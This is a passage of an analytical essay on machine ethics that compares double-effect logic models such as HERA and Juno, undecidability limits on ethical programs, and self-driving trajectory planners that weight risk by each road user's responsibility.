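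A HERA model lists the available actions and gives a true-or-false equation for each consequence. It also records the utility of each action and consequence, and what the agent intends by each action. The case of the police officer needs only two equations:

gunman dies = officer shoots

four officers die = not (officer shoots)

Let each death count as −1 and each survival as +1, and suppose the officer intends only to save the four. HERA then checks five conditions:

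| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| The act itself is good or neutral | Passes, if shooting has a utility of 0 |
| The agent intends nothing bad | Passes |
| The agent intends something good | Passes |
| Nothing bad is a means to something good | Passes: if the gunman somehow survived the shot, the equations would still save the officers |
| The consequences add up to more than 0 | Passes: 4 − 1 = 3 |

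So the officer may shoot. But suppose the modeller had written the second equation as

four officers die = not (gunman dies)

This is a natural way to describe a gunman whom only death will stop. Under that description, his death is the means of saving the officers, so the fourth condition fails and HERA forbids the shot.

A more realistic model would include the wound that stops him. If the wound has even a slightly negative utility, it is a bad means and HERA again forbids the shot. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes the same problem in a smart home controlled by Juno, a reimplementation of HERA. The house was on fire in the dark, and people needed light to find their way out. The model gave "lights on" a utility of −1 for the electricity and "people are safe" a utility of 10. Juno did not evacuate the house because the light was a means to safety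 and had negative utility.

Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, so it is no longer a means. A modeller could do the same for the gunman by attaching the negative utility to his pain rather than his wound. This works for a bullet that disables his arm, but not for pepper spray, because the pain is much of what stops him.

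When there is only one victim, the fifth condition gives a strange result for a doctrine that began with self-defence. Killing one gunman to save one person comes to 1 − 1 = 0, so HERA forbids it, and so does Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version with its threshold of 0.5. The modeller can avoid this by counting the victim's life as 100 and the gunman's as 1, which is Sweeney's ratio for an attacker who acts on the spur of the moment. But the verdict then depends on a weight for blameworthiness, and HERA has no rule for choosing it.

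The two original equations don't identify the gunman as an attacker. They have the same form as HERA's equations for the trolley, with the gunman in place of the workman. Lindner and colleagues say that their models contain no explicit agents, so the program can't distinguish the death of a liable person from that of an innocent person sacrificed as the lesser evil.

HERA can represent one extreme of exposure, a victim who would die anyway. In its boat example, an overloaded boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throws the biggest passenger into the sea. The double-effect principle permits this because he would have died anyway, so the crew's act is not a necessary cause of his death. The same reasoning would let a machine blast open the flooding cave, which Sweeney's equation forbids. But the model has only two values, so if the passenger would have had a small chance of surviving,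 the modeller must either ignore that chance or treat him as safe.

### Rules compared with weights

Suppose two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. They have the same utility function and the same options, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use this example to show that utilities alone don't determine intentions. Only the act of the car that doesn't intend to kill dogs satisfies the doctrine of double effect.

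Sweeney's equation can't represent this difference, which a buyer would want to know about. Bad intentions are a good reason to take a car off the road, but not to override it during an emergency. A safety system that blocked every act that failed the doctrine would make the dog-hating car hit the person instead of the dog.

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, use the example of a hospital robot to argue for explicit rules. The robot has enough power to revive the patient in front of it, but then couldn't reach its charger, and other patients will probably need reviving later. A robot that maximises expected utility can therefore leave the patient and go to the charger. Baum and colleagues think it should stay, and add that even people who disagree should worry that nobody would trust a robot they had seen turn away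 from a dying patient. This is a good argument about trust, but the hospital might soon lose that trust if three patients died because of the rule.

Rules also make a refusal easier to explain. HERA can report that a plan failed because it used harm as a means, whereas a total of 90,900 needs much more interpretation. But the clause about means has no threshold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, traditional Catholic versions absolutely prohibit killing as a means. A machine following them would not push the man off the footbridge to save a million people, while Sweeney's machine would push him to save about 91,000.

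Fault and exposure come in degrees, so a rule needs added premises to account for them. A programmer could write "if a driver is grossly negligent, his injury counts for a third as much", and a logic with a utility function could represent this, but the programmer would need a basis for choosing a third. *Strength Factors* (2017) added grades of uncertainty to the same family of logics, but these measure how strongly an agent believes something, which is different from degree of fault, since an agent can be certain that a driver was only slightly careless.

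The two approaches can be combined by using the clauses about intention and means to rule out some options and replacing the plain count of deaths in clause 2 with weights adjusted for fault. This would let the machine shoot a lone gunman to save one victim and still forbid pushing the man off the bridge, but both sets of premises would remain disputed.

### What no program can decide

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, argue that a machine can have all the information relevant to a choice with one clearly right answer and still be unable to find that answer. In their example, a supposedly reformed villain has written software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot must release her if the software will never send a train onto a closed track where people are working, and detain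 her if it ever would.

The argument uses Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program H could always tell whether any given program would eventually stop. Someone could then write a program D that takes a program as input and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own code. D runs forever if the program would stop, and stops if it wouldn't. When run on its own code, D would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so H can't exist.

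A robot cannot correctly judge all of the engineer's possible switch software, even if she promises that it always finishes quickly. For any program B, she can write software that, given an input of length n, runs the first n steps of B and sends the train onto the closed track only if B has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly, and it is dangerous on some input exactly when B eventually stops. A robot that judged all such software correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

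The robot could try longer and longer inputs and would eventually catch any dangerous software. But if the software is safe, the search never ends and an innocent engineer stays in custody.

The theorem shows that no single method gets every program right, but any particular switch may still be open to analysis. Englert and colleagues accept that the hard cases may be rare and contrived. The example also leaves out the obvious option of letting the engineer go and not installing her software. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a proof of correctness that a computer can check, and checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

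Most everyday decisions about harm don't involve predicting what an arbitrary program will do on every possible input. HERA's models are finite, so its checks always end, though they can be slow. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) shows that checking a whole plan for double effect is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is partly because harm can be a means through several steps together, so the obvious check tries deleting every combination of effects. With 10 effects there are 1,024 combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion, but steering a car into a barrier involves only a few effects.

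Undecidability is more relevant to the self-locking gun, because the gun's logic includes first-order logic, for which no program can always tell whether a proof exists. A search that has found nothing may just need more time, so the gun needs a time limit. Since it locks when it finds no proof, an officer's gun could lock even though a valid proof exists. But even a prover that always finishes is useless in a gunfight if it takes ten seconds.

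In another of Englert and colleagues' examples, you see a villain pulling a lever to send a trolley towards some workers, and you shoot her. You didn't know that the switch had rusted solid and the workers were never in danger. A perfect theorem prover would have made the same mistake, because its premises would have included the false claim that the switch worked.

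## Responsibility in the planning of self-driving vehicles

The logical systems in the previous section start from a description that somebody writes by hand. A self-driving car must continually produce its own description of the road, and it mostly deals with small risks rather than certain deaths. Any trajectory planner, the software that determines where the car will be over the next few seconds, distributes risk, whether or not its designers meant it to. For example, a car driving between a lorry and a cyclist can make the cyclist safer by moving towards the lorry, but this puts its own passengers at more risk.

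Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner that deliberately distributes risk, and they have published its code. The planner includes a number for how responsible each road user is for the danger, so it is a useful comparison for Sweeney's equation.

### From a path to a risk

The planner repeats four steps:

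1. It generates many possible trajectories and calculates the risk that each one imposes on every road user.
2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level that isn't empty.
4. It follows the trajectory with the lowest cost, then starts again at the next time step.

Risk here has a precise meaning:

risk = probability of collision × estimated harm

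A neural network predicts each road user's most likely path, with a spread of possible positions around it. The planner uses these predictions to calculate the probability that each road user will be in the same place as the car at the same time.

Harm runs from 0 to 1 and stands for the probability of a serious injury, which the researchers estimated from American crash records. It depends mainly on how much the collision changes a person's velocity:

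change in A's velocity = mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B) × speed of A relative to B

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 14 metres per second hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 13.3 metres per second and the car's by about 0.7. The model has a separate curve for pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer more harm than people in vehicles from the same change in velocity. It does not account for age, gender or damage to property.

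The second step applies a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking some cyclists would exceed it and staying behind them would not, the car stays behind. If every trajectory exceeds the limit, the planner stops considering comfort and travel time and compares them by risk alone. The researchers don't say what the limit should be, because they think society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

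### The cost function

The risk part of the cost combines three principles, each with its own weight, and then makes a deduction for responsibility.

| Principle | What the planner tries to keep low |
|---|---|
| Bayes | The average risk to all road users |
| Equality | The average difference in risk between two road users |
| Maximin | The worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely |

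In his doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) explains why minimizing average total harm isn't enough. Suppose one option gives a single person a 50% chance of a harm of 1, and another gives each of two people a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The first option has the lower average total harm (0.5 rather than 0.6), but many people would prefer the second because it spreads the risk and avoids the worst harm.

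For the deduction, each road user *i* has a responsibility rᵢ of at least 0 and below 1. The 2022 paper multiplies each person's risk by their responsibility and subtracts the sum of these products from the Bayes cost. With two road users, each person's risk has a weight of 0.5 in the average. If a pedestrian's responsibility is 0.6, the formula as printed gives her risk a weight of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so these two terms would reward the car for endangering her.

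Geisslinger's thesis warns of exactly this danger and avoids it by dividing the deduction by the number of road users, *n*. The Bayes cost and the deduction then combine into

discounted average = [(1 − r₁) × R₁ + … + (1 − rₙ) × Rₙ] / n

where Rᵢ is each person's risk. A pedestrian with a responsibility of 0.6 now has 40% of her risk counted, and making her less safe always raises this part of the cost.

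The factor 1 − r has the same form as Sweeney's 1 − h × c for someone fully exposed to the harm. But in Sweeney's model, a person already in the path of the harm has a much weaker right to life, whereas a person in the car's path has a high risk, so the planner gives more weight to avoiding them. The planner also does not distinguish between hitting someone by swerving and by carrying on.

The equality term can also make the planner raise its passenger's risk without lowering anyone else's. Suppose one trajectory gives a pedestrian a risk of 0.08 and the passenger a risk of 0.01, and another leaves the pedestrian at 0.08 but raises the passenger's risk to 0.02. With equal weights and no responsibility, the Bayes and equality costs come to 0.115 for the first and 0.11 for the second, so the planner would choose the second. Philosophers call this levelling down. Geisslinger's correction doesn't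 prevent it, because the correction applies only to the Bayes term.

### Legally reachable positions

The planner must determine who would be responsible for a possible collision without information about anyone's intentions. It does this by calculating a reachable set for each road user, which is the area that road user could physically reach by a given time without breaking traffic rules.

A pedestrian stands on the pavement two metres from the car's lane. At a normal walking pace, she could be in the lane in under two seconds. If her light is green, her reachable set includes the crossing, so she isn't responsible for a collision there. If it is red, the set stops at the kerb. A collision in the road would then be outside the set but physically within her reach, so the planner classifies her as responsible.

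The set gives only a yes-or-no answer, so something else has to determine how large r should be. Geisslinger says that failing to indicate seems less serious than running a red light, but leaves the values to future research.

The planner also bases responsibility on how much room a driver had to avoid the collision and on the danger that a vehicle brings to the road. In a rear-end crash, for example, it assigns responsibility to the driver behind, as insurers usually do. It also assigns every motorised road user a small responsibility that depends on the vehicle's mass, even if the driver has done nothing wrong. This resembles Bazargan's view that a careful driver is slightly responsible for the danger she creates.

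Three features protect vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The harm model assigns them a higher risk in the same collision, the equality and maximin terms penalize leaving them much worse off than people in cars, and the planner discounts the risk to motorists. These features do not guarantee that vulnerable road users end up safer than the passengers.

In the terms used for Sweeney's model, r mixes two quantities. For the driver who runs into the car in front, r measures responsibility for endangering others, as blameworthiness does. For the pedestrian at the red light, it mostly measures responsibility for her own danger, as c does. The planner discounts both people's risk in the same way.

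### A pedestrian who steps out

Suppose the pedestrian walks out against the red light, just ahead of a self-driving car with one passenger. The car can brake in its lane, or brake and swerve into an empty parked lorry. Both options exceed the maximum acceptable risk, so only risk counts. The figures below, including the pedestrian's responsibility of 0.6, are illustrative.

| | Brake in lane | Swerve into lorry |
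|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian's risk | 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 |
| Average risk | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| Average after the discount | 0.02 | 0.032 |
| Difference in risk | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Discounted average plus difference | 0.12 | 0.082 |

If only the average mattered, the car would swerve to protect a pedestrian who was crossing legally but brake in its lane for this one. It would switch from swerving to braking when the pedestrian's responsibility exceeded one third, or 0.4 if the passenger also had a responsibility of 0.1 for travelling by car.

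The other two principles, maximin and equality, ignore responsibility. The worst possible harm is 0.50 whether or not the car swerves, so maximin favours neither option. Equality favours swerving, and with equal weights it outweighs the discount, so the car swerves however responsible the pedestrian is. A responsibility of 0.6 changes the decision only if equality has less than about a quarter of the weight of the average.

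Nobody can tell from r alone how much protection a careless pedestrian loses. Geisslinger designed an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, to find the weights for the three main principles. It asks nine questions, each a choice between two ways of distributing risk between two people, and each answer rules out some combinations of weights. The questions describe only probabilities and harms, not who caused the danger, so the answers can't be used to set values for responsibility. Geisslinger says the same method could be extended to cover responsibility.

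### What the simulation tested

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their ethical planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of simulated traffic situations. Some were recorded from real traffic, and some were written by hand to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. The ethical planner weighted all its principles equally.

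The researchers looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish planner did, but it exposed other people, especially vulnerable road users, to much less. The crashes in the simulation gave less clear support for the ethical planner, because harm to vulnerable road users was similar under both planners. The researchers attribute this partly to the small number of accidents.

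None of this tests the responsibility principle, which Geisslinger and colleagues left out of the evaluation because the other road users in the simulation follow fixed paths and don't react to the car. Such a simulation can't test whether the discount makes people behave more responsibly. But the researchers could still measure how the discount redistributes risk by taking scenarios in which somebody breaks a rule, running the planner with r at 0 and then at 0.6, and comparing who gets hurt.

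The incentive is one of their main arguments for the principle, because they worry that pedestrians will step in front of self-driving cars knowing the cars will stop. But the discount does little to prevent this. If the car can stop safely, braking removes the pedestrian's risk without endangering anyone else, so the planner still has a reason to brake whenever the pedestrian's responsibility is below 1. The discount matters mainly when the car can't protect everyone, and a pedestrian who relies on its brakes doesn't expect that situation.

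The discount also has a worrying effect in ordinary driving. As long as a trajectory is below the maximum acceptable risk, the planner weighs risk against comfort and travel time. If the pedestrian's responsibility is 0.6, her risk can rise to 2.5 times its usual level and still add the same amount to the discounted average. The car might therefore pass her a little faster or closer to save a few seconds. It would be better to apply the discount only when protecting her would put someone else at risk, and to count her full risk against comfort and travel time.

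### Who should bear the risk

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister appointed, states in its rules that people who take part in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who are not involved. The rules are non-binding recommendations, as the law firm Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published* (2017) points out.

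This is a constraint, whereas the planner has only weights. Suppose the parked lorry isn't there, and swerving would instead endanger a cyclist who is riding legally in the next lane. Her risk is 0.06, as the passenger's was before, and the passenger's is now 0. With equal weights and the same worst harm, the discounted average and the inequality together come to about 0.08 for braking and 0.061 for swerving, so the car swerves towards the cyclist to protect a pedestrian who walked through a red light.

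A planner could follow the commission's rule by excluding such trajectories before it compares costs, but its programmers would have to decide who counts as uninvolved. Someone sitting outside a café clearly does. The cyclist is taking part in traffic but adds little danger to it, so it isn't obvious whether she counts as uninvolved.

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* (2020), the philosopher Antti Kauppinen argues that the answer should depend on liability to harm, which he says the debate about self-driving cars has ignored. He argues that it is not always right simply to minimise harm. He thinks that, other things being equal, people should bear the risk if they voluntarily and foreseeably create a risky situation when they have reasonable alternatives.

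This seems hard to deny when somebody creates the danger recklessly. More surprisingly, Kauppinen also applies it to passengers, arguing that merely choosing to use a self-driving vehicle usually makes a person liable to some degree, and that the vehicle should therefore by default shift the larger share of the risk from innocent outsiders to its users. In the example with the lorry, this is a reason to swerve, and a much stronger one than the planner's small discount for motorists.

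But the pedestrian also chose to take a risk when she could have waited for the light. So Kauppinen's principle applies to both people, and the question is which of them is more responsible. Most people would probably say the pedestrian, since the passenger is using the road as everyone expects. Visitors to the Moral Machine also preferred to spare people who were crossing legally.

On Kauppinen's principle, liability also differs between passengers, because those who lack a reasonable alternative are less liable. A man with a disability may have no other way to get to hospital, while another passenger could easily have taken the train. The car would need this information about its passengers, and many people would find it intrusive to be asked.

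One objection to any discount for rule-breakers is that a minor traffic offence should not make a person's life count for less. A pedestrian who crosses against a red light might get a small fine, but the discount could let a car take a higher risk of killing them. Geisslinger acknowledges that people might see the discount as a kind of punishment, and suggests presenting it instead as a responsibility to avoid collisions, like the duty to give way.

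The new description doesn't change what happens to the pedestrian. A better reply is that if the car swerves, the passenger bears a risk that exists because the pedestrian ignored the light. Somebody has to bear that risk, and giving the pedestrian more of it needn't be a punishment. McMahan uses this argument from fairness about the careful driver. It supports a discount only when the alternative is to endanger somebody else, and it doesn't support a large discount for a small fault. The planner's formula allows r to be 0.99 for any offence and doesn't tie the size of the discount to how seriously the person misbehaved.

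### Why she crossed

Another objection is that the car can't see why somebody broke a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues borrow Kauppinen's example of one pedestrian who runs into the road out of carelessness and another who is running for his life from a pursuer. Both are outside their reachable sets, so the planner treats them alike. Geisslinger and colleagues accept that a car's information is limited in this way, but say engineers shouldn't leave ethics out altogether because of it.

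A planner could average over the possible explanations, as Sweeney's machine does over levels of blameworthiness. In the lorry example, suppose again that only the discounted average matters. The pedestrian's responsibility is 0.6 if she was careless and zero otherwise, so if the car assigns a probability *q* to carelessness, her expected responsibility is 0.6 × *q*. The car brakes in its lane when this exceeds one third, or when *q* is above about 56%.

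That is far lower than the 99.999% certainty Sweeney's machine must have before it may kill a suspect to save one person. The standard is lower because the planner gives an innocent person only 2.5 times the weight of a careless one, while Sweeney's machine gives an innocent person tens of millions of times the weight of a would-be murderer. The car's mistakes about motive are therefore less serious, but it will make more of them. A car that always assumed carelessness would be wrong about every pedestrian who was fleeing, confused or following a broken signal.

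Few people would consider a six-year-old who runs after a ball as responsible as an adult who did the same. But the German commission's rules forbid distinguishing between people by age in unavoidable accidents, according to the summary by the research centre iMOVE Australia. A planner that obeys this rule must either discount the child's risk as much as an adult's or give up the discount for everyone. A programmer could argue that using age to judge responsibility is different from valuing young lives more, but the car would still treat two people differently because of their ages.

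Kauppinen draws a stronger conclusion from the car's limited information than Geisslinger and colleagues do. He thinks that if automated vehicles can't take account of everything that affects liability, there is a moral reason to restrict their use, though other reasons may outweigh it. Human drivers also can't tell in half a second why somebody is in the road, and restricting self-driving cars could lead to more deaths if they crash less often than human drivers do.

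Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, avoids much of the problem by arguing that cars should brake by default rather than take evasive action when a crash is imminent. A car with this rule doesn't need to determine whether a pedestrian is at fault or a cyclist is uninvolved. It also wouldn't swerve into a lorry to avoid hitting a man running from a pursuer, although doing so would lower the total risk.

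### Later planners

More recent planners have mostly developed the measurement of risk rather than responsibility. Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, added a further cost for total risk and a better prediction network to the Munich planner, then compared the two versions in 2,000 scenarios:

| | Original planner | Wei and Wang's version |
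|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |
| Harm to the car's occupants | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to all other road users | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Harm to vulnerable road users | 3.11 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by almost a fifth, but harm to vulnerable road users rose by about a tenth. Their share of the harm to people outside the car went from 29% to 42%. Hölzer warns of this kind of result, where a system causes fewer crashes but shifts harm towards the people with least protection. Wei and Wang suggest that the weight on their new cost may have caused this shift, but they also changed the prediction network, so the comparison can't confirm it.

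*Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes a planner that learns by trial and error and must keep ethical risk low. Dangerous situations are rare in recorded traffic, so the training repeats them more often. The risk measure follows the Munich formulation, which combines the probability of a collision with its severity for the car and for others, regardless of who caused the danger.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, argue that risk can depend on whose perspective a planner takes. If a self-driving car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, it may predict exactly where both vehicles will go, while the other driver doesn't know it's there. Their planner estimates how uncertain other road users are about the car's movements. It can then minimise the risk from the car's perspective (egoistic), the risk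 from everyone else's perspective (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective).

They tested these options in 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk by between 7.5% and 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by between 8.4% and 22.3%. The altruistic planner had the worst overall results, because it put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer. For Kauppinen's proposal, these results suggest that moving some risk to passengers can make everyone else safer, but that ignoring the passengers' risk altogether may achieve little.

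These results have limits. The researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, as low, moderate or high, because models that could predict it are at an early stage. The simulated road users also didn't react to the car.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the 2022 planner for considering risk only from the car's perspective and ignoring differences between road users in uncertainty and severity. The criticism about uncertainty is fair, but the one about severity seems too strong, since the earlier harm model gives a pedestrian and a car very different harms in the same collision. Their own planner has no term for responsibility. Someone could add one by replacing the equal average of the egoistic and altruistic costs with weights that depend on who created the danger, but these weights would need the same justification as r.

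No production vehicle is publicly known to use responsibility weights of this kind. The Munich code runs in a simulator, and its developers last updated it in July 2023, according to the entry *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* in the software index Ecosyste.ms. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason not to adopt Kauppinen's default, because buyers prefer cars that protect their passengers. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) expresses doubt that firms would comply with ethical limits on distributing risk if doing so reduced their profits.

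Manufacturers rarely publish their cost functions, so a car that gave less weight to the risk to careless pedestrians could be on the road without anyone outside the company knowing. The lower weight would then affect only who got hurt, since it couldn't encourage anyone to cross more carefully.
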